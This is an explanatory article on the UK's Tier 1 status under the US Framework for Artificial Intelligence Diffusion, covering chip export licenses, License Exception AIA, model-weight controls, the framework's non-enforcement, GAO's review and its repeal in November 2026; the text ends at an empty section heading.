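# The UK's Tier 1 status under the US AI Diffusion Framework, and the framework's withdrawal

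## The framework and its three groups of countries

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion was a US rule on exporting advanced AI chips and the most capable AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls on commercial and dual-use goods, published it on January 15, 2025, five days before the end of the Biden administration. The framework required a license to send the chips to any country but exempted most buyers in 18 allied countries, including the United Kingdom. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the framework, but most of the text stayed in the regulations until a new rule removed it on November 19, 2026.

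### Export licenses and AI chips

An export license is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. Most goods leave the United States without one. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The EAR also cover reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. BIS reviews applications under a policy that it announces in advance, such as a presumption of approval or denial. Where it sees little risk, BIS can create a license exception, which lets exporters ship without applying if they and the buyer meet stated conditions.

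AI chips came under these rules because training the most advanced models takes thousands of them, running together for months. In the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that such models could speed up foreign armed forces' decisions and help people build weapons of mass destruction, mount cyberattacks and carry out mass surveillance. Large clusters of chips are also easier to control than trained models, because a trained model is essentially a file of numbers, called model weights, which a thief can copy and send anywhere immediately.

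The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to chips made abroad. A foreign-made chip going to a destination the rule covers falls under the EAR if the chip, or the major equipment in the plant that made it, is the direct product of specified US technology or software.

### What British buyers needed before 2025

BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022. It required exporters to get a license to send the most powerful ones to China, or to certain organizations on the Entity List, a US list of foreign parties that face extra licensing requirements. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed both the definition of a controlled chip and the list of destinations.

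The new definition was based on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power. TPP is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI training when BIS wrote the framework, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). The top category of controlled chips began at 4,800 TPP, less than a third of that. A chip with at least 1,600 TPP also fell into the top category if its performance density, or TPP relative to chip area, was high enough. BIS added the density test to stop buyers from getting around the control by buying a larger number of smaller data center chips.

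The new list of destinations relied on the EAR's lettered country groups. From November 2023, exporters needed a license to send controlled chips to countries in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country was also in group A:5 or A:6. The D groups cover countries that raise national security concerns (D:1) or missile technology concerns (D:4), or that are under US arms embargoes (D:5). Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that countries in A:5 get the most favorable treatment under license exceptions. As of January 1, 2024, the country tables in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) listed the UK in A:5 and in none of the D groups.

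The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 therefore required no license for an ordinary British buyer. A British university or cloud company could order any number of H100s without signing a certificate. However, the 2023 rule required a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, because BIS had learned from public reporting that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. A Chinese-owned data center in London, for example, needed a license. The general bans on prohibited end uses and on dealing with listed parties also applied in Britain, as they did everywhere.

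### A worldwide license requirement, followed by exemptions

The controls up to 2024 covered even small numbers of chips reaching particular countries. With the framework, BIS turned to large numbers of chips going anywhere else, because a cluster big enough to train a leading model carried some risk of theft or diversion even in an ally with a strong export control system. BIS therefore required a license to export the top category of chips to any destination, and extended the foreign direct product rule by replacing its list of country groups with the word "worldwide". Less powerful controlled chips kept the 2023 list of destinations, so nothing changed for British buyers of those chips. The framework also introduced the first US export controls on model weights, which covered unpublished models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more computational operations.

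BIS required a license from everyone, then sorted the world's countries into three groups. These are commonly called Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3, though the regulations list the countries without using those names.

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 allies. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Spain and Italy. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Buyers in Tier 1 could use a new license exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), subject to conditions on ownership, use and onward transfer. British buyers had previously needed no license, but now had to qualify for an exception to a license requirement. BIS therefore accurately described the rule in its preamble as making "minimal changes" for these destinations, while the White House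 announcement was wrong to say that "No restrictions apply to chip sales to 18 key allies and partners."

Tier 3 was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS kept the existing strict rules for them.

All other countries were in Tier 2, where the framework limited quantities. The White House gave the limits in "advanced GPUs" (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI training). It did not name a GPU model, but dividing the rule's TPP figures by the H100's TPP of 15,800 gives almost exactly the same numbers. For example, the smallest allowance was 26.9 million TPP, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s.

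| Route for a Tier 2 buyer | Limit as the White House stated it | Limit in the rule | In H100s, at 15,800 TPP each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no license | About 1,700 GPUs per order | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per calendar year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses | 50,000 GPUs per country | 790 million TPP per country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licenses, where the government has an agreement with the US | 100,000 GPUs per country | Up to double the country limit | 100,000 |
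| National validated end user | 320,000 GPUs over two years | 5,064 million TPP per company per country by 2027 | 320,000 |

In describing the limit in the first row, the White House spoke of chip orders, which suggests that a customer could place several. The regulatory text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), instead limited each buyer's total shipments from all sellers over a calendar year. The exporter also had to obtain a certificate from the buyer and send BIS a copy.

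Larger purchases needed a license. BIS would presume approval of applications until the country reached its allocation, and after that its policy was to deny them. A government could raise the allocation by giving the US government assurances about protecting the chips. The White House described arrangements that would align a country's export control, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States.

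The last row concerns validated end users, companies that BIS approves in advance to receive controlled chips. A "national" validated end user needed a separate authorization for each country where it wanted to operate, and its allowance there grew each quarter, from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. These chips did not count against the country's allocation. BIS set the allowances to keep such companies roughly 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. The framework set no limit on the number of chips for British companies building in Britain.

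### How BIS chose the 18 allies

BIS gave two criteria for Tier 1. The destination's government had to have measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies. The destination also had to have an "ecosystem" in which firms would have the ability and incentive to use advanced AI models in ways that served the security and foreign policy aims the US shares with its allies. BIS did not explain, where it set out these criteria, how any particular country met or failed them. The second criterion is loose enough to justify many different lists of countries. The first is easier to check, and the UK had recently built up a record on it.

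In April 2024 the British government brought new export controls on emerging technologies into force. According to Cooley's *UK Introduces Export Controls for Emerging Technologies* (2024), they applied to exports to any country and covered items ranging from certain semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to cryogenic cooling systems and quantum computers. The controls added three entries to the UK's control list. Hogan Lovells' *New export controls* describes one entry for semiconductors and related equipment, one for quantum technology and computers containing certain integrated circuits, and one for additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). The Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU), which administers UK export licensing, told exporters in *NTE 2024/04* (2024) that the UK had committed to these controls along with "a number of like-minded countries".

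The United States introduced its counterpart on September 6, 2024, using the same technique it later applied to AI chips. BIS imposed license requirements, some of them worldwide, on semiconductor, quantum and additive manufacturing items and exempted selected partners. Morgan Lewis' *US Expands Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor Tech to Secure Industry Leadership* (2024) called it notable that a worldwide requirement covered even Canada, Australia and the UK. The exemption was a license exception called Implemented Export Controls, which BIS reserved for countries that had implemented equivalent technical controls. The UK qualified at the outset. BIS's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) lists the UK as eligible from August 27, 2024 for additive manufacturing equipment and related software and technology.

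A US Census Bureau notice to exporters, *New BIS License Type C70*, lists seven countries that could use the exception: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the UK. All seven were in Tier 1 four months later. The UK's place on the list shows that the US had recently compared the UK's controls with its own, item by item, and accepted them as equivalent. However, the exception did not cover AI chips such as the H100, and the overlap does not prove that BIS chose the Tier 1 countries on this basis.

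The UK also had a closer licensing relationship with the United States than most of the other 17 allies did, through AUKUS, its security partnership with Australia and the United States. In April 2024, BIS's *Export Control Revisions for Australia, United Kingdom, United States (AUKUS) Enhanced Trilateral Security Partnership* (2024) removed license requirements for Australia and the UK, widened the license exceptions open to them and narrowed restrictions based on end use and end user. BIS deleted the UK's marks for the first columns of national security, regional stability and missile technology from the Commerce Country Chart, the table in the EAR that shows which reasons for control require a license for each country. Less than two weeks later, a separate rule on firearms restored the marks by mistake, but BIS corrected the error in *Conforming and Clarifying Changes to the Export Administration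 Regulations (EAR)* (2024) before it could take effect.

The AUKUS changes did not exempt British buyers from the framework, because BIS wrote the new chip requirement as a separate regional stability control that applied to all destinations, regardless of what the country chart showed. If the UK had not been on the Tier 1 list, it would have faced the same limits as the rest of Tier 2.

Portugal, for example, had been in group A:5 alongside the UK, so the 2023 controls had required no license for ordinary Portuguese buyers either. In December 2024 BIS excluded 33 countries, including Portugal and the UK, from certain license requirements for chipmaking equipment (*Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*). Six weeks later the framework put the UK in Tier 1 and Portugal in Tier 2, with a national allocation of 50,000 GPUs. Poland and Switzerland, which had also been in A:5 and on the December list,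 were treated the same way as Portugal. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in Tier 1.

Taiwan, by contrast, entered Tier 1 even though it had been in A:6, a less favored group than A:5. BIS had evidently drawn up a new list for AI, and a country's standing in the existing export control system did not determine its tier. Doubts about diversion do not easily explain Portugal's treatment, since BIS had just trusted it with chipmaking equipment. The looser "ecosystem" criterion may have decided such cases, though BIS did not say so.

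## What Tier 1 status allowed the UK and what it required

Legally, Tier 1 status meant being listed in paragraph (a) of "Artificial Intelligence Authorization Countries", supplement no. 5 to part 740 of the EAR. The framework added this supplement, and the paragraph named the United Kingdom, the other 17 allies and the United States. The listing did not permit any export by itself, but other provisions depended on it. Sellers could ship advanced chips to most British buyers under License Exception AIA, without applying for a license. If AIA did not cover a shipment to Britain, BIS would normally presume approval of a license application. British companies could also receive the weights of controlled AI models, and could apply to become universal validated end users, a status for companies building data centers in several countries.

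Companies and universities bore the duties that came with these permissions. The regulatory text that AGORA reproduces required nothing of the British government in return for Tier 1 status.

### License Exception AIA

AIA was section 740.27 of the EAR. Under the text in eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, a chip buyer had to be located and headquartered in a Tier 1 destination. Its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, also had to be headquartered in one. These could be different Tier 1 destinations. For example, the London office of a Japanese company qualified, as did a British company with a German parent.

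The headquarters test was much stricter than the one in the 2023 chip controls, because it excluded any buyer headquartered outside the 19 listed destinations. An Indian or Swiss company's British subsidiary had needed no license before the framework, but it could not use AIA.

BIS narrowed the exception the day after publishing it, so that some of the chips qualified only if they came from an "approved" or "authorized" designer. According to the law firm Covington, the approved list consisted mainly of Western multinational chip designers. Designers headquartered in Taiwan or in country groups A:1 or A:5 could count as authorized if they agreed to give their manufacturers certain information for BIS. They had until April 13, 2026 to apply for approval. The UK was in A:5, so British designers could use this route. The change probably made little difference to British buyers of chips from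 large American designers.

Before the first shipment, the seller had to obtain a certificate from the "ultimate consignee", which AIA defined as the entity that owned the chips. Each buyer signed only once. It acknowledged that the chips were coming under AIA and agreed that, without authorization from BIS, it would not:

- send or transfer the chips to an end use or end user that part 744 of the EAR prohibits
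- send or transfer them to an entity located or headquartered outside Tier 1, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered outside it
- use them to rent computing power to such an entity for training a controlled AI model.

The limit on transfers also applied within Britain. A British company would have needed permission from BIS to sell its used H100s to the Manchester subsidiary of a Polish company, because Poland was not in Tier 1. Licence exception AIA also covered domestic transfers, so British resellers had the same paperwork duties as American exporters.

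The text was inconsistent about when sellers had to submit the certificate to BIS. Paragraph (a) of the section required them to submit it before any shipment of chips. Paragraph (c) limited that duty to sales to buyers receiving a cumulative 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. Paragraph (c) is more specific, and Covington also describes the duty as applying to large orders. However, BIS did not specify the period over which sellers should add up shipments or whether they had to count chips from other suppliers, although it had specified both in the exception for small orders.

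A buyer could still order more after reaching 253 million TPP. Under AIA, the seller had to file the certificate before the first shipment but did not have to wait for BIS to approve the purchase. The seller's remaining duties were to give the buyer each item's export control classification number and to send a written notice, which could be an email, with every shipment.

Some British purchases would not have needed AIA. A revised exception called Advanced Computing Authorized covered powerful chips that were not designed or marketed for data centers, and it was available everywhere outside Tier 3. British buyers could also use the small-order exception, but AIA was simpler for an ordinary buyer because the small-order exception required the seller to send BIS a copy of the buyer's certificate whatever the size of the order.

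### Receiving and storing controlled model weights

Exporters needed a license or an exception to send controlled model weights to any country, including the UK. The threshold for control was 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, but if matching the most capable published model took more than that, the higher number became the threshold.

The control could also apply to models that British companies trained in the UK. BIS wrote a new foreign direct product rule for model weights, which treated the computing equipment as the plant and the model as its product. If a company in London trained a large enough model on chips subject to the EAR, the model's weights were subject to the EAR too, and the company would have needed a US license or an exception to send them to Paris. Further training or fine-tuning outside the United States did not remove the weights from US control.

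AIA authorized many of these transfers, but under a different test than for chips. The recipient or its ultimate parent had to be headquartered in Tier 1, but the recipient could be located anywhere outside Tier 3. A British company could therefore receive controlled weights at a data center in Portugal, even though AIA did not allow it to receive chips there.

The wording left it unclear whether the exception covered a company headquartered in London with a Tier 2 parent. Read literally, it did, because only the company or its parent had to be headquartered in Tier 1. The licensing policy suggested otherwise. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, BIS would presume denial where the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside Tier 1.

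Wherever the recipient stored the weights, including in Britain, the building and its computer systems had to meet US security standards. These standards were in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidelines for validated end users (supplement no. 10 to part 748). They included the controls of FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services, and yearly certification by a FedRAMP-accredited assessor. The server area could not have windows, and the operator needed either guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

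Other requirements dealt with theft over a network. The operator had to keep the weights on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data, and limit how fast information could leave through each interface. If an interface's permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined programming interface. The operator also had to vet staff and run a program against insider threats. BIS gave companies until January 15, 2026 to comply with these three paragraphs of the rule.

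US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. Under the framework, BIS waived the license requirement for model weights in such cases if the person was a permanent regular employee of a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Tier 1. A qualifying AI company could therefore give its permanent foreign staff in London access to its own models without applying for a license for each person.

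### Universal validated end users

AIA was enough for a British company building only in Britain or other Tier 1 countries. Universal validated end user status was for companies that also wanted to build in Tier 2. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, a notice to exporters, describes this status as a single authorization to build data centers anywhere outside Tier 3. To apply for it, a company had to be headquartered in Tier 1 or have an ultimate parent there.

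In return, the company had to keep at least 75% of its computing power in Tier 1 countries and no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. The Bureau of Industry and Security measured computing power as the total TPP of all the top-category chips that the company, its subsidiaries and its parents owned. A British company did not have to keep any minimum share in Britain, so it could have put all its chips in another Tier 1 country, such as Norway.

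American companies with this status had to keep at least 50% of their computing power in the United States. An American cloud company that owned one million H100s, for example, could place up to 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 in Tier 2 countries. If it used its whole Tier 2 allowance, it would have 250,000 left for all 18 allies, so each chip it placed in Britain would leave one fewer for allies such as France or Japan. Once the company had half its chips abroad, it would have to add one in the United States for each one it added in Britain.

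That limit would have affected British access to computing power only if American companies wanted to keep about half their chips abroad. It also applied only to companies that chose universal status. An American company without that status could send chips to its own British data centers under AIA without keeping a minimum share in the United States. BIS counted the chips a company owned, so chips it rented from a British data center operator would apparently not have counted toward its foreign total.

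A company with universal status also had to notify BIS 180 days before shipping chips to a data center in a new location and 60 days before moving chips between countries under the authorization. It had to report its chip holdings twice a year, meet the security standards described above, and show that it did not depend on advanced chips or certain networking equipment from companies headquartered in Tier 3. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed universal status.

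### How the rules would have applied in five cases

The following cases are hypothetical and assume that BIS had enforced the framework as written.

**A university supercomputer.** A British university orders 5,500 H100s, about 87 million TPP, for a supercomputer on its campus. It meets the location and headquarters tests, so the supplier can use AIA, and the university signs one certificate. The supplier does not have to send the certificate to BIS, because the order is about a third of the size at which paragraph (c) required that. The university can use the machine for as long as it likes, but it needs BIS's permission to give the old chips to a partner university in Poland.

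**A British-owned cloud company** buys 20,000 H100s, or about 316 million TPP, for a data center in England. AIA applies again, but this time the supplier has to file the certificate before the first shipment. The order is 40% of the 50,000 chips that Poland's whole national allocation would have allowed. If a Tier 2 company bought the cloud company, suppliers could not use AIA for later deliveries.

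**A London subsidiary of a Tier 2 company.** A Polish company's subsidiary wants chips for a data center in London. It meets the location test but fails the headquarters test. The small-order exception would allow about 1,700 H100s a year across the whole corporate group. For a larger order, the supplier needs a license.

The licensing policy was ambiguous about UK subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Tier 2 countries. One provision presumed approval for any shipment to a Tier 1 country, while another applied the Tier 2 country limits to companies headquartered in Tier 2. Perkins Coie and Covington describe the presumption as covering shipments to Tier 1 countries, which would favor the subsidiary. The supplier would still have to submit a purchase order, and BIS would generally limit the license to the quantity on it. These licenses would generally last one year instead of the usual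 four.

The British cloud company with 20,000 H100s in England now wants to build a data center near Lisbon. AIA does not cover the new chips because Portugal is outside Tier 1, and the company cannot move its existing AIA chips there without authorization.

Universal status would not help much, because the 7% limit would allow the company only about 1,500 H100s in Portugal (7% of a new total of about 21,500), fewer than the small-order exception allowed in a single year. National validated end user status would allow far more, starting at about 40,000 H100s, but BIS might first seek assurances from the Portuguese government. The company's supplier could also apply for an ordinary license. BIS would presume approval because the company is headquartered in Britain, but it was unclear from the text whether that presumption would still apply once Portugal had used up its allocation.

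**Renting chips to a Tier 2 customer.** An Indian company wants to rent the 20,000 H100s in England to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the chips ran at a fifth of their peak 8-bit speed, the training would take about five months. The cloud company received the chips under AIA, so its certificate forbids the rental unless BIS authorizes it. The Indian company could still rent the same chips to train a smaller model or run an existing one, if no other rule prohibited that use.

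The certificate would not apply to chips that the cloud company had bought before the framework. The control on weights would still apply, and BIS would presume denial of a license to send the finished model to India. BIS also added this kind of rental to its list of "red flags" that exporters should look into. The cloud company should ask whether the customer plans to export the model. If so, it should apply for a license or tell the customer to get one, because it could otherwise be aiding a violation.

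### Which of these duties BIS enforced

British organizations could buy any number of chips for their own use in Britain, but they would have had to accept US conditions on their ownership, where the chips went next and whom they rented the chips to. BIS never enforced those conditions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the requirements due to start on May 15, 2025. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that removed most of the framework, states that the framework "has never been enforced".

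The unenforced duties included the certificates and shipment notices, the filing at 253 million TPP, and the limits on resale and rental that came with AIA. They also included the license requirement for model weights, the related security standards, and the shares of computing power that universal validated end users had to keep in Tier 1 or the United States. These duties were still unenforced when the January 2026 deadline for the security standards passed, but the text of AIA remained in the eCFR in August 2026.

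Controls older than the framework, such as the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers in Britain, continued to apply.

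## How the framework was withdrawn, May 2025 to November 2026

People use "the rescission" to refer to three separate acts: the Commerce Department's announcement that it would repeal the framework, BIS's policy of not enforcing it in the meantime, and the legal repeal 18 months after the announcement. The UK's Tier 1 listing and the conditions of License Exception AIA remained law until the repeal.

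### The press release of May 2025

Commerce announced both the planned repeal and the non-enforcement policy in a press release, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the framework. It published two versions of the release, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, later compared in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce wrote in a PDF dated May 12 that it had "initiated" a rescission, and on a web page dated May 13 that it had "announced" one.

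Commerce told GAO in January 2026 that it had only begun the process of making a new rule, and that the framework would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until that process ended. The repeal was therefore unfinished, but the instruction to enforcement officials had applied immediately.

Commerce had planned to publish a notice formalizing the repeal "shortly", according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block. In an early attempt, BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it on March 13, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports. BIS had described this project in the government's published agenda as rescinding "portions" of the framework, with a more streamlined rule to follow.

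### The arguments for and against withdrawal

Commerce objected mainly to the burden on industry. According to Jenner & Block, BIS called the framework "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement. Commerce also said the framework would damage US relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to a second tier.

Critics outside government had made similar points since January 2025. Nvidia, the largest seller of the affected chips, called the framework "misguided" and argued that it would restrict widely available technology without making the United States safer. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, argued that export limits on most of the world would push buyers toward non-American suppliers and so weaken American leadership in AI.

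Most of this did not apply to the UK, because British buyers faced no quantity limits at home and so had no reason to look for other suppliers. The complaint about bureaucracy did, since British buyers would have had to meet AIA's conditions. The quantity limits also mattered to any British company that wanted to build data centers in Tier 2 countries.

The officials who wrote the framework saw it as a way to enable exports as well as restrict them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary presented the new license exceptions and the validated end user program as ways to facilitate shipments to destinations that raised no security concerns. The framework was also meant to keep most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries, which gave Tier 1 countries an advantage in attracting them. Withdrawal ended that advantage before it had any practical legal effect.

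The better argument against withdrawal is that it left a gap in the controls on remote access to chips. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US export controls therefore did not stop data centers from giving remote access to customers in countries that could not freely buy the chips. The framework would have closed part of this gap, because buyers using AIA had to agree not to rent chips to companies from outside Tier 1 for training the largest models. Commerce dropped that condition in May 2025 and had no replacement ready.

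BIS's decision to restrict remote access in November 2026 suggests that the risk the framework addressed was real, but does not show that a worldwide license requirement was needed to deal with it. The new control is aimed at customers from China and other arms-embargoed countries, and does not apply to Polish and Portuguese companies.

### GAO's decision of May 12, 2026

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the rescission announced in the press release was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to disapprove the rule using special procedures. GAO answered in decision B-337935, which considered the planned repeal and the non-enforcement policy separately.

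GAO decided that the planned repeal was not yet open to review because it does not treat interim steps as rules. For example, it had earlier found that a federal standards agency's draft guidance was not a rule, because the agency was still taking comments and the draft changed nobody's obligations. Commerce likewise still had to make a new rule to repeal the framework, and said it had not taken the necessary steps.

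The framework was still law, because an agency does not remove a regulation by announcing that it intends to repeal it. GAO noted that the worldwide license requirement was still in the regulations in April 2026.

By contrast, GAO found that the non-enforcement policy met the definition of a rule, which for this purpose is broadly an agency statement with future effect that carries out policy or describes the agency's procedures. GAO reasoned that Commerce had issued the policy, that it covered everyone subject to the framework, and that it governed how BIS would act from then on.

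Commerce argued that the policy was not a final action, citing a test from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., under which an action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. GAO replied that courts use this test to decide when someone can sue an agency, not what Congress may review. GAO also saw no sign that the policy was provisional, since Commerce had not asked for comments or issued a draft, and had already told its staff not to enforce the framework.

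Commerce also argued that it had only used its discretion over enforcement. The Congressional Review Act exempts rules about an agency's own procedures if they do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders. GAO had applied this exemption, for example, to a pause in penalties for student loan borrowers. In that case, however, payments remained due, interest kept accruing, and the government planned to resume penalties after a year.

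BIS had set no such end date. GAO found that BIS had suspended the framework's licensing and reporting requirements, and eligibility for its license exceptions, for everyone. Commerce had also weakened its case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". GAO concluded that the exemption did not apply and that Commerce had to submit the policy to Congress before it could take effect.

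This is a fine distinction, because neither the text of the framework nor the borrowers' loan agreements had changed. But GAO had recently taken the same view of a regulator that used a press statement to drop a reporting requirement for credit unions.

The decision changed little in practice. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, points out that GAO cannot force BIS to enforce a rule, though it thinks the decision added to the confusion about enforcement. Pillsbury, another law firm, says companies are left to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. For example, a supplier sending H100s to a British university could skip the AIA certificate as long as BIS kept to its policy, but the certificate was still a legal condition of the exception.

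### The guidance of May 31, 2026

Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to send controlled chips to Chinese-owned companies, even those outside China. For the top category of chips, the framework moved this requirement into the same paragraph as its new worldwide license requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, it also became unclear whether the older one still applied to those chips.

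According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the non-enforcement policy did not cover shipments to buyers such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in London, so those shipments still needed a license.

Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) treats the guidance as closing a real ambiguity. Trump administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. BIS maintained that the requirement had applied throughout. Even so, it told legitimate data center operators that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using or servicing chips because of the guidance.

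The guidance also complicates BIS's later statement that the framework "has never been enforced". BIS did not enforce the framework's new requirements, but to enforce an older requirement, it was relying on a paragraph that the framework had rewritten.

### What the rule of November 19, 2026 removed and kept

BIS repealed most of the framework in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule that took effect on the day of publication. According to BIS's press release (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, so BIS may still revise the rule.

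The rule ended the worldwide license requirement for chips. Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, lists the other deletions, including License Exception AIA, the small-order exception, and supplement no. 5 to part 740, which contained the Tier 1 list. Removing that supplement ended the UK's formal Tier 1 status.

BIS also removed the control on model weights and the related foreign direct product rule, so a London company that trains a very large model no longer needs a license under those rules to send the weights to Paris.

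The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that two parts of the framework survived. One is License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which covers shipments for developing, producing and storing chips. The other is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. An H100 made in Taiwan therefore still falls under the EAR when it goes to Britain. An ordinary British buyer does not need a license for it, but BIS can apply its controls on particular users and uses.

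### Which countries now need licenses

The rule restored the earlier license requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will divert chips. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the license requirement for these five countries if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

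The UK is not one of the five, and it was not in any of the three D groups when BIS wrote the 2023 controls that the new rule restores. Its position is therefore close to what it was before the framework. The table applies the old and new rules to hypothetical purchases of H100s, assuming no listed party or prohibited use is involved.

| Purchase | Framework as written | Since November 19, 2026 |
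|---|---|---|
| A British university buys 5,500 for its campus | License exception, with a signed certificate | No license |
| A Polish company's London subsidiary buys 5,500 | License | No license |
| A British cloud company buys 20,000 for a data center in Portugal | License or validated end user status | No license |
| The same British company buys 20,000 for Singapore | License or validated end user status | License |
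| An American cloud company buys 20,000 for Singapore | License or validated end user status | No license, if the exporter meets the reporting requirements |
| A Chinese company's London subsidiary buys 5,500 | License | License |

British companies therefore became freer to build in most of the former Tier 2, but they are now at a disadvantage to American competitors in five countries. Under the framework, they could at least have applied for universal validated end user status there.

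The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and it did not exempt allies. These countries could face import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system.

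### The new control on remote access

The new control applies to data centers "wherever located", including in the UK. An exporter needs a license if it knows chips will go to a data center that provides a significant amount of computing power to a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H100s.

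Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among connected sites, because BIS counts linked data centers together. The control also covers chips that a data center already has, so an operator needs a license if it starts supplying Chinese customers above the threshold after the chips arrive. Operators that were already doing so before November 19, 2026 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one if they want to continue. BIS will consider applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops or posts on social media.

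The new control covers customers from far fewer countries than the framework's limit on renting out chips did, but it covers many more uses. It would now apply to a Chinese company that wants to run an existing model on 1,000 H100s in London, but not to an Indian company training a very large model there.

### The UAE's upgrade

The Trump administration had begun to change its treatment of individual countries before the repeal. The framework had placed the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in Tier 2. In July 2026 BIS improved the UAE's standing in the wider export control system, as the law firm Morgan Lewis describes in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

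Exporters to the UAE could use more license exceptions for items that BIS controls because of missile technology or chemical and biological weapons. BIS also lifted some restrictions on missile-related uses and on the activities of US persons. It said this would end restrictions on support for the UAE's drone programs. Morgan Lewis stresses that the license requirements for the items themselves remained.

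Despite the upgrade, BIS limited AI chip sales in the UAE to approved entities. An ordinary British buyer needs no such approval.

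## British reactions, access to chips and export control cooperation

British ministers appear to have said little in public about the UK's Tier 1 listing, either when BIS announced the framework or when Commerce said it would repeal it. This does not show that they approved of either decision.

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the framework on January 13, 2025, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The same afternoon Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, made a statement to the House of Commons (Parallel Parliament, 2025) on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, 2025). The plan was an independent report that the government had commissioned from the venture capitalist Matt Clifford.

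The Law Society of Ireland's *Tougher US AI chip-export rules concern EU* (2025) reports that the European Commission voiced concern within a day because the framework restricted some EU member states. Britain had no such grounds for complaint. Press coverage also gave British buyers little reason to worry. RTÉ's *Ireland to be exempt from new US rules on AI chip exports* described Ireland and the UK as "essentially" exempt. This was true of the quantities they could buy, but it left out the conditions of License Exception AIA.

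### What the exemption was worth

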